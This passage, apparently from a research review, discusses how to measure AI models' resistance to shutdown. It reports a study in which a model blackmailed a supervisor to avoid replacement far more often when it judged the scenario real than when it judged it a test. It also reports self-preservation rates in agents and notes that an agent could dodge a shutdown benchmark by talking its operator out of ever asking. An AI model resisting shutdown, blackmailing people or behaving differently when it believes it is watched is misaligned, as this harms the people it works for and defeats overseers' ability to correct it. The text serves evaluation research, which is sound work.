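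Actual models rarely switch cleanly from always complying to never complying, which makes the margin harder to infer. An imperfect planner's resistance rate depends on both its margin and its shortfall from optimal. A resistance rate of 4% fits a margin of 1 with a shortfall of 0.04 as well as it fits a margin of 25 with a shortfall of 1. Those two agents would behave very differently if resistance became slightly easier or more rewarding. Clark notes that it is still an open question whether frontier models represent shutdown as a cost at all.

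Tests also cover only some situations, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 emails that revealed a plan to replace it and a supervisor's affair. The model resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it wrote that it took the situation to be real, and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was being tested. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller effect, with self-preservation falling only from 68% to 60% when agents were told outright that they were in an evaluation. Tests built from recordings of real work may be harder to recognise. Models acting as judges rated the *SWE-chat* tests about as likely to be evaluations as transcripts of genuine use were, but they recognised the two benchmarks almost every time.

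*ShutdownMod* also begins only once a request has arrived, so an agent that talked its operator out of ever making one would score as fully compliant. Biyani and colleagues propose giving agents some influence over whether the request comes, and running the tests on models that researchers have deliberately trained to pursue a bad goal. The researchers would know roughly what such a model had learned to value, so they could see whether the test detects it.
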